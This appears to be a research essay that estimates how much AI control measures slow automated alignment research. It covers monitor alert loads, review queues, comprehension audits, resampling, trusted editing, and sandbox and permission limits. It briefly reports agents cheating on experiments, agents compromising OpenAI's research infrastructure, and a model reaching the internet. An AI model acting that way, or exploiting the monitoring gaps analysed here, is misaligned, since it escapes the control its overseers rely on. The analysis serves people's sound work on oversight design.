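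Individual alerts would also be nearly useless. If one action in a million is harmful, 14 of the day's actions are harmful, and even a monitor that catches all of them would also raise 14,400 false alarms. A reviewer would see about a thousand alerts for each real problem, or about 23 with the stricter error rate. Security analysts already work under this kind of load. Srikumar and Nguyen describe teams that face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important ones, and they give a burnout rate of 71% among staff in security centres.

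In practice, developers can get the number of alerts far below these figures. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the company's earlier system for monitoring coding agents analysed tens of millions of runs in its first five months. About 1,000 runs led to alerts that needed human review, many of them from deliberate tests. That is fewer than seven a day, or less than two hours' work a day at 15 minutes each. None of the alerts reached the highest level of severity.

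A short list of alerts can mean that the monitor has missed problems. Developers can reduce the number of alerts by raising the level of suspicion needed to trigger one, but they usually learn that this has hidden a problem only when something else uncovers it. Adding automated layers is a better way to cut false alarms, because they can resolve doubtful cases without a person. This uses more computing but saves reviewers' time, which suits a team with plenty of computing and few experts.

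### What a human audit costs

A monitor raises an alert only when it detects something suspicious. A flawed experiment may contain nothing that looks like an attack, so a developer may also want people to audit research that raised no alarm. In the example, the five agents produce 160 methods. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each, the audit takes 40 hours and costs $6,000. The agents' inference costs at most $960 (240 agent-hours at $4 each). Checking a method therefore costs $37.50, compared with at most $6 for the inference that produced it.

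Auditing one method in ten takes four hours and costs $600. The developer could instead spend those four hours on the winning method alone, the one it wants to use. That would be better if the other 159 methods had no further influence, but in the August experiment the agents copied and extended one another's code, so a flaw in a rejected method could survive in the winner.

A trusted model would be far cheaper than a person. If it needed the same 40 hours at $4 an hour, the whole audit would cost $160. But the developer would then depend on a model that may not follow the agents' harder arguments. The developer could reserve people for the methods the model could not understand, but difficult research might involve many of those.

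The example also understates what inference costs a company as a whole. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, citing the company's stock-market filing, that Anthropic's own Claude use, valued at customer prices, exceeded its monthly staff costs in April 2026. (Those staff costs exclude pay in shares, and customer prices are presumably higher than the company's own costs.) By September, the value was more than 250 times its January level. If an agent uses hundreds of dollars of computing on one experiment, a $37.50 audit adds little to the bill. Reviewers are still scarce, because a company can start another thousand agents much faster than it can hire another person who can judge their work.

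### Why queues grow so quickly

The price of an audit leaves out the time that work spends waiting for one. In the simplest model of a queue, one reviewer takes work in order of arrival, the work arrives at random moments, and reviews vary in length around an average of S. If the reviewer is busy for a fraction u of the time, the average wait before a review begins is

W = S × u / (1 − u)

The fraction u/(1 − u) is the average number of pieces of work that a new arrival finds ahead of it, including the one under review, and each takes S on average. As u approaches 1, the reviewer has less and less spare time in which to clear a backlog, so a brief rush of work causes delays that last much longer than the rush. For 15-minute reviews the waits are:

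| Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15 minutes |
| 80% | 1 hour |
| 90% | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 95% | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 99% | 24 hours 45 minutes |

If a reviewer has 10% of the day free, filling half of that time more than doubles everybody's wait. A manager who sees only the free time may overestimate how much more work the reviewer can take on.

In the example, a new method arrives every 18 minutes, so a reviewer working around the clock would be busy 83% of the time. If the agents work on other methods while they wait, the average wait is 75 minutes. If each agent instead stops work until its method is decided, the queue is shorter, because waiting agents submit nothing new. A method then takes about 27 minutes from submission to decision, and the five agents complete 23% fewer cycles. If the reviewer audits one method in ten, the queue almost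 disappears.

Real reviewers sleep, so one person working two eight-hour days could review at most 64 of the 160 methods, and a method submitted at five in the afternoon would wait 16 hours before anybody looked at it. Reviewing all of them as they arrived would take several people on shifts. Some of them would often have nothing to do, but in the formula that idle time keeps the waits short.

Sharing a queue also shortens waits. If two reviewers are each busy 90% of the time, work waits about 64 minutes in a shared queue, compared with 135 minutes if each reviewer has a separate one. But both reviewers have to be able to review the same things, and a specialist in deception tests may not be much use on a question about training methods.

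### Anthropic's study of its own staff

An October 2026 study by Anthropic suggests its staff already have little spare attention. The study used internal data and 17 interviews with employees, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. In sessions where a person and an agent work together, the agent spends around 80% of the time waiting for the person. Business Today reports that the share of such sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising agents rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

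The study also found that by August, these agents worked six times as many hours as the people who directed them. Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) reports that time in meetings had risen 20% in a year, which the company attributed to the need to confirm decisions face to face. It also reports that a fifth of staff said in April that their job had changed from doing tasks to "managing Claudes". One engineer told the researchers about facing "an army of Claudes" that all needed attention.

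The 80% includes waiting that control measures don't cause. Agents wait for instructions, decisions and feedback as well as for approvals, and the published figures don't separate these. Most of the waiting is probably for direction, which people would have to give even to an agent they trusted completely. Waiting also doesn't always reduce productivity. If somebody reads an agent's answer an hour after it is ready, that hour counts as waiting, but the person may have spent it on something more useful.

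The study matters for control measures because its queueing formula implies that a little extra work for a busy person can make requests wait much longer. Suppose a researcher already spends 85% of the day answering requests from agents, each taking about 15 minutes. The average wait is 85 minutes. If a new safety rule adds 24 minutes of similar work a day, the researcher is busy 90% of the time and the average wait rises to 135 minutes. The rule takes up 5% of the day but lengthens the average wait by 59%, even for requests unrelated to safety.

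Better agents can relieve some of this pressure. Anthropic found that human interventions per internal session with its coding agent fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The relief lasts only if interventions per session fall faster than the number of sessions grows. Agents' hours have grown since then, as has the share of sessions spent managing agents, which suggests that the relief has not lasted.

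### Comprehension audits

When reviewers are short of time, they can approve work they haven't understood. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for signs of this in public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. They counted the comments that human reviewers left per thousand lines of changed code. By June 2026, the rate for changes with detectable AI use had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level, and the rate for other changes to 46%. The share of changes without detectable AI use that got any human review stayed at about 80%. One would expect this pattern if people were still signing off on changes but reading them less closely. However, reviewers may simply have fewer objections, and public projects differ from the private research of large companies.

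Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand the research they are responsible for. Independent auditors would choose an important piece of work, such as a finished experiment or a change to a training recipe, and study its code, results and history. They would then question the people in charge of it, at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes. The researchers could use AI tools to find and display material but not to answer the questions. Together, they would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and why they made their main decisions, and be reasonably familiar with the findings. They would not have to explain neural network behaviour that the field as a whole can't explain.

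The auditors would give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the team would have to stop developing the work, and the company would have to hold back any release that depended on it, until the team had fixed the gap. After repeated failures, a department could lose its permission to release anything. The research team could appeal, and managers would not be allowed to hold the result against individual researchers.

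The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are. If a fraction f of all work would fail and the auditors pick n pieces at random, the chance that they find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Auditors need 17 audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if 25% of the work would fail, and 90 if only 5% would. Bodkin and colleagues suggest 17 audits per quarter as a modest budget and would rely on warning signs, such as code that nobody commented on, to find rarer failures sooner.

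The proposal doesn't estimate the total cost. If each meeting involves three researchers and two auditors, and the auditors together spend 16 hours preparing for it, seventeen audits would take roughly 400 hours, or $60,000 at $150 an hour. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 1,601 methods from Anthropic's August experiment would also take a reviewer about 400 hours.

Researchers would lose more time between audits than during them, because they would have to keep up with their agents' work in case they were audited. If each researcher in a department of 100 spent an extra half-hour a day reading, the department would lose 3,000 hours a quarter, more than seven times as much as the audits themselves would take. And if a quarter of the work really would fail, about four of the 17 audits would end with a team stopping its work. It is debatable whether the output lost in this way would have been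 useful, since others may not be able to build on a result that nobody in charge can explain.

Nobody has yet tried the audits at a large AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues call for a pilot without binding consequences. They accept that the grading rules are immature and that auditors who depend on a company for income or access may hesitate to fail it. They present the audits as a complement to control measures. A team could understand its experiment well enough to pass and still miss a flaw that a hostile agent had planted.

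### Cheaper review and what it gives up

Sampling saves the most reviewer time. It works well for recurring faults but badly for a single serious one. If 2.4% of the example's 160 methods involved cheating, as in the August runs, there would be about four such methods, and a random audit of 16 would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one. Over five such experiments, that chance would rise to 88%. But if only one of the 160 methods contains a dangerous flaw, the audit has a 90% chance of missing it.

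Developers can improve on a random sample by having reviewers spend most of their time where a mistake would do the most harm. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend this for companies that use agents, with close monitoring for loan decisions and much less for meeting notes. In alignment research, a method about to go into a released model deserves more attention than a half-hour trial on a small one. But the developer has to decide in advance which work is harmless, and a result from a trial that got little review may later become the basis for something important. Reviewing a small random sample of the rest, as OpenAI does with its 5%, gives the developer a chance to find out that it misjudged which work was harmless.

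Batching reduces the time reviewers spend recalling the problem and the benchmarks. If this takes five of the 15 minutes in each review, a reviewer can assess eight methods on the same fault in 85 minutes together, instead of 120 minutes separately. In the example, though, a batch of eight takes more than two hours to fill, and the average method waits about an hour before the review can start. Batching suits work in which the agents have plenty of other things to try.

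Another option is to let the agents continue and check their work afterwards, as many people who work with agents already do. The Decoder reported, based on Anthropic's data, that experienced users of its coding agent approve fewer steps in advance than new users but interrupt more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5%. In research, however, other work may already depend on a faulty result by the time somebody finds the fault.

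How much time a team loses by reviewing methods afterwards depends on how common faults are. Suppose four of the 160 methods are faulty, the reviewer gets to each one six hours late, and a quarter of the methods that the agents produce in the meantime build on it. The team then has to discard about five methods for each fault and loses 30 agent-hours in total, an eighth of its time. If it had stopped for approval each time, it would have lost 23% of its cycles. With eight faulty methods, reviewing afterwards would lose 25%, so approval in advance would be slightly better. This comparison doesn't apply if an action can do harm that a later review can't undo.

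Reviewers would also get through more work if the agents explained their experiments better. The short papers that the August agents wrote in advance gave a reviewer something to compare with the code. If clearer papers reduced the average review from 15 minutes to 12, a reviewer who had been busy 90% of the time would be busy 72% of the time, and the average wait would fall from 135 minutes to 31. But the agent under review writes the paper, and a well-written paper can make a weak experiment look sound. Shorter reviews are safe only if the reviewer saves time by finding things faster, and still opens the code to check that the agent ran the experiment described in the paper.

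## Resampling and trusted editing: discarded and rewritten work

Once a monitor or reviewer flags a piece of work, the developer can ask for another version (resampling) or have a weaker, trusted model rewrite the doubtful part (trusted editing). Resampling uses more compute and can throw away good ideas. Trusted editing usually keeps the idea, but it puts the weaker model's work inside a stronger model's experiment.

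No published study seems to measure how much either technique reduces the output of alignment research. The closest evidence comes from two runs to which Chen and colleagues added a novelty filter. Most of the other evidence comes from mathematics questions and software bugs, where a program can check the answer.

### The price of another draw

Suppose a developer discards a share r of all answers, and each new answer has the same chance of rejection as the first. The expected number of draws for each accepted answer is

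1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

which is 1.11 draws if r is 10% and 1.43 if r is 30%.

The formula underestimates the number of draws when the task itself causes the rejections. An agent that studies deception has to write deceptive prompts, and its second draft will contain them too. Suppose a monitor rejects 5% of drafts on nine tasks in ten, and 75% of drafts on the tenth. The average rejection rate is 12%, which suggests 1.14 draws per accepted answer, but the actual average is 1.35 because the tasks with the 75% rejection rate need an average of four draws each.

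The cost also depends on how much work each draw repeats. In the example based on the August experiment, a cycle takes 1.5 hours, and the first half-hour goes on reading, planning and coding. Rejecting the code at that point wastes half an hour. Rejecting the finished experiment wastes the training and evaluation as well. If nothing else limits the agents, the output retained is:

| Point of rejection | r = 10% | r = 30% |
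|---|---|---|
| Code, before training | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Finished experiment | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Resampling one line of code takes even less time. If the agent needs a minute to write a replacement, resampling once per cycle uses about 1% of its time.

Rejecting a run after it finishes wastes a lot of compute when the model is large. Chen and colleagues ran twelve agents for a week on a model with 32 billion weights. Each agent had eight chips, and together they submitted 341 trained models, or about one per 47 chip-hours. At a 30% rejection rate, redrawing finished runs would add an average of 20 chip-hours to each accepted one. The same rate would add about 13 minutes to a half-hour run in the main August experiment.

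A developer could also draw several answers at every step, whether or not anything looks wrong, and keep one. Drawing n answers multiplies the generation cost by n. In August the model fees came to at most $6 per method, so three draws would raise them to at most $18. Training would cost no more, because only the chosen script runs. But if generation made up half of a team's computing, three draws would double the total, and R would fall to 0.5 if computing were the bottleneck.

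### What the extra draws can give back

The developer can recover some of this cost by using the extra draws to find a better answer. *FunDM* (2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks with about eight attempts at each. Picking an attempt at random would solve 55 tasks on average, while the attempts picked by a model acting as judge solved 74. A perfect judge would have picked a successful attempt for all 100, because the test used only tasks with at least one success and one failure. Selection therefore had more room to help than it would in a test that included tasks the agent always passes or always fails.

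The gain from keeping the best of several attempts can be much smaller. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents built machine-learning models, which were scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Keeping the best of three attempts raised the median score by 0.008, and the best of ten raised it by 0.014. The extra attempts mostly protected against an unusually bad one. That protection may justify generating three attempts instead of one for an important experiment, but hardly for a half-hour trial.

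Selection also can't yield a correct answer if none of the draws contains one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) adds that more draws raise the chance of having a correct answer but don't ensure that it is picked. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured both limits by drawing 16 answers per question from each of three models on 150 competition mathematics questions. The most common answer was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right 87.7% of the time, so even a perfect judge could have added only about nine percentage points over majority voting.

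Asking the same model to think again rarely changed the result, but having it write programs worked better. When at least six of eight programs agreed on a different answer, switching to that answer corrected 2.6 errors per 100 questions and introduced none. For an alignment team choosing among several drafts of a script, a short trial run is probably more informative than another opinion from the model that wrote them.

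These gains all depend on choosing drafts for quality. A developer who instead picks the draft that looks least suspicious gets a better experiment only if that draft also happens to be the best.

### How unusual ideas disappear

One simple way to avoid a strange answer is to sample several and keep the most common. This works well when the model is usually right. But if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the most common answer across many samples will nearly always be the wrong one.

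Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested voting over 64 answers with two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting made a correct result less likely on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, because the gains on a minority of questions were large. An average can therefore hide losses on questions where the model's usual answer is wrong, as it may often be on open research problems.

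The loss can be larger in research, where a few ideas may account for most of the value. Suppose an agent proposes 160 methods, of which 16 are excellent and worth ten units each, and the other 144 are worth one unit each. The total is 304 units. The excellent methods look stranger, so a monitor flags 40% of them and only 10% of the rest. It flags 13% of all proposals, but if the developer drops these, the team loses 26% of the value.

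Redrawing helps less than one might expect, because most of the replacements are ordinary. The table compares the results when the developer ends up with 160 methods each time:

| Procedure | Proposals drawn | Excellent methods kept | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every first draw | 160 | 16 | 304 |
| Redraw whatever the monitor flags | 184 | 11 | 259 |
| Keep the most ordinary of three | 480 | 0.2 | 161 |
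| Keep the best of three, with a perfect judge | 480 | 43 | 550 |

The last two procedures draw the same number of proposals, but one yields more than three times the value of the other. Keeping the most ordinary of three proposals eliminates almost every excellent method, because an excellent method survives only if all three draws are excellent. This matters much less for routine code, since nothing is lost if an agent opens a file in the most ordinary way. A developer could therefore apply the rule to code but not to the choice of method.

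Evidence on how much research agents need unusual ideas is mixed. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a finding by Audran-Reiss and colleagues that the diversity of an agent's ideas predicts its performance on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning tasks. In *FML-bench* (2025), agents built on the same underlying model tended to do better when they explored more varied ideas, but variety was not decisive when the model changed.

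Chen and colleagues found no such relationship. Their agents usually settled on one approach per fault. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Scores kept rising while the variety of methods stayed flat or fell slightly. On problems like these, a filter that favours ordinary methods might do little harm for much of a run.

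A rule that prefers whatever has been most common so far could still do harm when a better method appears. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents started with ordinary fine-tuning and switched to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it performed better. Such a rule could have delayed the switch.

The novelty filter allowed the agents to train only methods that a judging model rated above 60 out of 100 for surprise, which is the reverse of choosing the most ordinary draw. The filter left the power-seeking score unchanged, but the winning method for power-seeking was far safer in simulated conversations, while the winning method for sycophancy was not. With one run per fault, this shows only that an unusual method can have value that the main score does not measure.

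Model judges are poor at telling which unusual ideas are good. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), no model's ratings of research ideas correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, and the models' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) reports that changes to the set-up, such as telling the judge that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel, reversed more than half of its verdicts on the same pairs.

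Judges' mistakes don't always favour convention. *HindSight* (2026) compared judges' ratings with research that later appeared and found that the judges preferred ambitious, broadly stated ideas to technically grounded ones that looked incremental. A developer who relies on such a judge could lose good ideas, whether unconventional or incremental-looking, and would do better to choose by experimental results where experiments are easy to run.

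### The average quality of edited work

If a trusted model rewrites a share e of the agent's work at its own level of quality, the average quality is

(1 − e) × strong + e × weak

Suppose the agent's work is worth 100 and the trusted model's is worth 60. If the trusted model rewrites 10% of the agent's work, the average is 96, and if it rewrites 30%, the average is 88. The quality factor q in the formula for R is then 0.96 or 0.88, respectively.

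When the trusted model rewrites a fraction e of the agent's work, the proportional loss in quality is e × (1 − weak/strong), where weak and strong are the values of the trusted model's and the agent's work. The loss therefore grows as the gap between the models widens. If the trusted model's work is worth 60, rewriting 10% lowers quality by 4% for an agent whose work is worth 100, and by 6% for a new agent whose work is worth 150. The developer still gets more from the new agent than from the old one, but loses a larger share of the new agent's quality.

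Using the average makes sense if a flaw in one part leaves the rest intact, which isn't true of many experiments. If a rewritten line lets test questions into the training data, the result is worthless however good the other 399 lines are. A crash does less damage, because the agent notices it and can fix it.

Suppose an experiment has 20 steps and every one has to be right. The agent gets each step right 99% of the time. A trusted model rewrites two of the steps, or 10% of the work:

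| Trusted model's reliability per step | Average reliability of all steps | Chance that the experiment is sound |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 99% | 82% |
| 95% | 98.6% | 75% |
| 90% | 98.1% | 68% |
| 80% | 97.1% | 53% |

With a trusted model that is right 90% of the time, average reliability falls by less than one point, but the team gets 17% fewer sound experiments. If the model is right 80% of the time, the team gets 35% fewer. Real losses could be larger if monitors tend to flag the most unusual steps, since a weaker model probably understands those least.

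### Weaker models revising stronger ones

*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on a weaker model's edits. The study tested 48 pairs drawn from 12 open-weight models. One model in each pair answered questions in mathematics, general knowledge, coding and reasoning, and the other read the full answer and returned it either unchanged or corrected. The two models then swapped roles.

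When the weaker model reviewed the stronger one, accuracy fell by 1.6 points on average. It fell significantly in 22 of the 48 pairs and rose significantly in eight. Significant drops were more common when the gap between the models was large, occurring in 10 of the 13 pairs with a gap of at least 14 points and in 12 of the other 35. The largest drop was 12 points, in coding.

Weaker reviewers did about twice as much damage when the two models were far apart in ability, because there were more questions that only the stronger model had answered correctly. These made up 30% of questions in the far-apart pairs and 14% in the closer ones. The reviewers spoiled the correct answers to these questions at similar rates, about 13% of the time in the far-apart pairs and 16% in the closer ones.

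Trusted editing could lose more per edited piece than the average of 1.6 points found here, because these reviewers were free to leave an answer alone and usually did, while a trusted editor has to change the lines that the monitor flagged. The reviewers also tended to follow the answer they were shown. On questions that only the weaker model could solve alone, its final answer was right 17% of the time after it had read the stronger model's wrong one. An editor may therefore leave an honest mistake in place even when it could have done that part correctly from scratch.

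Whether editing improves accuracy depends on how much of the edited work was wrong to begin with. Suppose a share a of it is right, and the editor corrects a share w of the wrong pieces and spoils a share c of the right ones. Accuracy rises only if

w/c > a/(1 − a)

If 85% of the work is right, a trusted editor has to correct wrong pieces at more than 5.7 times the rate at which it spoils right ones to improve the work overall. At 95% the ratio is 19. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) reports break-even ratios of roughly 5 to 9 for models that reconsidered their own answers after an expert disagreed. Accuracy fell by 1.9 to 16.1 points in the five models that took the full benchmark, and only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough to avoid a loss. False alarms therefore make trusted editing more harmful, and if most of the work a monitor flags is sound, even a careful editor may do the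 research more harm than good.

An alternative is to have the trusted model write its own version without seeing the agent's, and then choose between the two. In Zhang and Shrestha's tests, a small statistical selector that chose between independent answers was 2.7 points more accurate than review by the weaker model, and it used less compute. But the selector was trained on questions with known answers, and a simpler rule that needed none scored 3.7 points lower than the stronger model alone. Alignment teams rarely have solved problems to train a selector on, and if the doubt is about the agent's aims, choosing its version may defeat the purpose of using a trusted model.

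### Changing hands in the middle of a project

In trusted editing during a long project, the trusted model takes over the agent's code, and the agent then continues from the trusted model's code. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, studied each direction of handoff separately on 500 real software bugs, using a strong and a cheap model from each of the Claude and GPT families.

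When the strong model started and the cheap one finished, the pair kept 50% of the strong model's advantage with Claude and 79% with GPT. When the cheap model started, the strong model recovered only 47% of the advantage with Claude and 36% with GPT after taking over. With Claude, discarding the cheap model's work and starting again solved 79% of the bugs at $0.90 each, while continuing from it solved 69% at $1.61 each. These handovers transferred much of a task at once, so a trusted model that rewrites only 20 lines should do less damage. But if a trusted model has rewritten a large part of a project, the results suggest that a fresh attempt by the agent may be both cheaper and better than continuing.

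The cheap models did worse when they received the code without the record of how the strong model produced it. The share of the advantage they kept fell from 50% to 28% with Claude and from 79% to 53% with GPT. A trusted editor would probably benefit from the agent's notes too, though a developer who doubts the agent may not want its explanations to guide the editing.

The timing of the handover also matters. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBaton*, found that a weaker model could finish a programming task almost as well as a stronger one if the stronger model had already built and tested a substantial part of it and narrowed down what remained. In one case, handing over 45% of the way through gave a success rate of 72.6%, compared with 73.5% for the stronger model alone. This is encouraging for small repairs to nearly finished code, but a monitor raises alerts whenever it detects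 something suspicious, which may well be at the start, when the design is still open. Li and colleagues also warn that frequent switching lets errors build up, and the stronger model must then spend effort recovering from them.

*SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents cope with one bad edit. While an agent was fixing a bug, a simulated user changed about seven lines of the code in a way that conflicted with the fix. Success rates fell by 7.7 points on average across nine models, and by 16.5 points for the worst affected. Claude Opus 4.8 lost only 1.8 points, but it processed 38% more text per task. The edits were wrong by design, so a competent editor would do less harm. A capable agent can evidently repair some of an editor's mistakes, which reduces the loss in quality but takes extra computing.

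Editors may also change more than the monitor flagged. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, had five models modify functions that they or the other models had written. The four open-weight models generally made larger changes to other models' code than to their own, and sometimes renamed things for no reason. The difference was at most 14%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such pattern. Asking for the smallest possible edit didn't reliably help, but training one of the models to make smaller edits halved their size. A larger edit means a larger e in the formula for average quality and gives the next reviewer more to read.

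### Redraw, edit or ask a person

If a monitor flags a training script before the experiment runs, resampling the script repeats half an hour of the agent's work, which costs about $2 at the August rate of $4 an hour. If the monitor rejects 30% of drafts, each accepted script costs just under $3. A five-minute edit by a trusted model at the same hourly rate costs about 33 cents, and an hour-long rewrite by a person costs $150.

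Resampling keeps the full quality of the agent's work but may lose the original idea. It is the natural choice for routine code, where another draft will do just as well. Trusted editing is better when the idea is promising and the doubtful part is small and easy to test. A person who understands the experiment can keep the idea without lowering the quality, but human time is often the bottleneck, and the script may wait in a queue for hours.

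If a trusted model's edit would spoil one experiment in five and a person's would spoil none, the person's $150 rewrite is worth paying for once a spoiled experiment costs more than $750, or 250 chip-hours at an assumed $3 each. A half-hour trial and a 47-chip-hour attempt on the 32-billion-weight model are both far below this threshold. But if scoring each method costs about $9 in model fees and chip time, a fault in an evaluation script that scores all 160 methods puts about $1,440 of work at risk. A one-in-five chance of losing that work is an expected loss of about $288, which is more than the rewrite costs. The case for a person is stronger if nobody would notice the fault, because other researchers would then build on the wrong result.

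After a run has finished, a trusted model or a person can rewrite a flawed analysis and keep the run. But rewriting flawed training code doesn't change the model already trained with it, so the team has to repeat the run or do without the result.

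## Restricted permissions and isolated research environments

Restricted permissions, such as a closed network or a fixed allowance of chips, limit what an agent can attempt at all, whereas monitors, reviewers and editors deal with particular pieces of its work. Once in place, these limits take up little of anyone's time, so a developer who measures lost productivity only by counting alerts and audits would see little loss.

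Restricted permissions and isolated environments can delay research, make experiments fail, or limit which methods an agent chooses. For example, an agent may need a dataset that isn't in its sandbox. If it asks staff for a copy and waits four hours, the experiment is late. If its code tries to download the data through a closed network, the experiment crashes, and the agent may spend half an hour working out why. If the agent already knows that requests take hours, it will probably choose a method that needs only the data it has. The developer then sees an ordinary experiment and can't tell whether it replaced a better one.

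### What Anthropic's August agents would have lost

Each of Anthropic's August 2026 agents ran a new web search before every proposal. It also had access to a shared literature survey, which came from the web and stayed open for additions. Partway through the sycophancy run, for example, an agent added a recipe from two recent papers for preserving a model's general skills during training. Cutting web access once the survey was finished would have prevented the new searches and additions like this one, while cutting it any earlier would have prevented the survey as well.

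In the sycophancy tests, cutting off the internet caused no detectable loss when the agents had a ready-made survey. But when Chen and colleagues repeated a condition, the results varied more than they did between conditions, so the comparison can rule out only a very large loss. The tests suggest that a developer who saves the relevant literature first can cut off the internet with fairly little loss, at least for a two-day experiment. In a project that lasts months, the saved papers would go out of date, and the agents would run into questions nobody had anticipated.

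Full isolation could reduce productivity more than this test suggests. The offline agents lost web search and the ability to fetch papers, but presumably they could still use public datasets, which 88% of all the methods in the study used. A developer who disconnected the sandbox completely would have to guess which datasets the agents would use and copy them in beforehand. Isolating the agents from one another might also lower performance more than isolating them from the internet, since removing the shared forum led to the lowest score in those tests.

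Limits on access to model weights would rule out some techniques, including activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, such as away from agreeing with the user. An agent that can only send a model text and read its replies can't do this. Steering appeared in 24% of all methods and in 74% of those from the unrestricted sycophancy run. The winning method in that run steered the model to produce a less sycophantic teacher, then trained the model to imitate that teacher. Steering was the main technique missing from the restricted sycophancy run that reached 18.7% instead of 26.4%.

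The agents also needed a range of models. Chen and colleagues used five small ones to cover the ten faults, because a model is a useful test subject only if it shows the fault measurably. They required a starting score below 0.9 on every benchmark, to leave room for improvement, and above 0.05, because a model that scores near zero may be unable to do the task. If an agent could use only one approved model, some faults might barely appear in it.

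The limit on computing had a less visible effect. Each method could use one chip for about 30 minutes, and the agents rarely proposed reinforcement learning, which usually needs more than that. Supervised fine-tuning made up 56% of their methods and preference optimisation 28%. Because the agents worked within the limit, the developer had no list of the reinforcement learning proposals it prevented, as it would have had if a monitor had rejected them. Nobody knows whether a larger allowance would have produced better methods.

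A narrow permission can also suit the job. When Claude Sonnet 5 worked on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, it could create training data but not propose new training methods. Chen and colleagues chose this restriction to keep each attempt fast and cheap, and the agent still closed 65% of the safety gap. They did not run the experiment without the restriction, so how much it limited the agent's progress is unknown. In tests such as Lim's (2026) simulation in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, narrower tool access lowers both serious failures and task success.

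### OpenAI's restrictions, July to October 2026

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of tightening permissions quickly. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the container service that it used for training. A container is an isolated workspace in which a program runs with the files it needs. When a model learns to write code by reinforcement learning, it writes a program, a container runs it, and the result determines the reward. This training therefore stops without containers, even if chips are available.

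OpenAI then restored the service with significant extra restrictions. It also paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed changes first.

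OpenAI used much less computing for reinforcement learning while teams rebuilt their workflows, though it hasn't published the size of the drop. The drop includes the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models went to testing the new safety and security measures.

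On 7 August, OpenAI introduced a second set of limits, this time specific to one model, Astra. Early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, meaning hacking skills at the most serious level in OpenAI's safety framework, so it now had to run in more secure research environments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal activities that didn't meet the stricter requirements and slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

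Moving the work to the new environments, with safety research given priority, took longer than the two-week pause. In mid-August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test the safeguards. Forkast reported that some lower-risk Astra training had partly resumed, and quoted Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of safety and alignment: "We are very far from everything running back to normal."

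The September alert about a model that had reached the internet through a configuration error led to a second pause for OpenAI's most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of these models resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed without internet access. In late October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and evaluating its most advanced models, so the loss of internet access looks lasting.

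### How much computing moved to other models

OpenAI doesn't give Astra's share of its reinforcement learning computing, but readers can calculate it from the company's figures for the week after the August limits. The computing allotted to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, and a 17.2% rise for other models offset about 85% of that fall.

Let a be the share that went to Astra-class models before 7 August. The fall removed 0.592a of the total, and the rise added 0.172(1 − a). Since the rise was 85% of the fall,

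0.172(1 − a) = 0.85 × 0.592a

which gives a ≈ 0.25. Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing. They lost about 15% of the total, the other models gained about 13%, and the total fell by only about 2%. Astra's share fell from a quarter to roughly a tenth.

The 2% figure comes from comparing one week with a period when restrictions had already cut the total. It leaves out everything lost since 20 July, so it doesn't measure the loss over the whole summer. It also covers only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed.

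The August limits may not have caused all of the movement between models. Some of the Astra work may have ended because the security tests were finished, and some of the increase for other models may have come from teams that had just repaired their workflows after the July shutdown. OpenAI considers the pattern consistent with researchers switching models, and has heard from staff who found other uses for the computing they could no longer use on restricted work. Switching probably explains a good part of the change, but the figures don't show how much.

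### Why busy chips don't prove steady research

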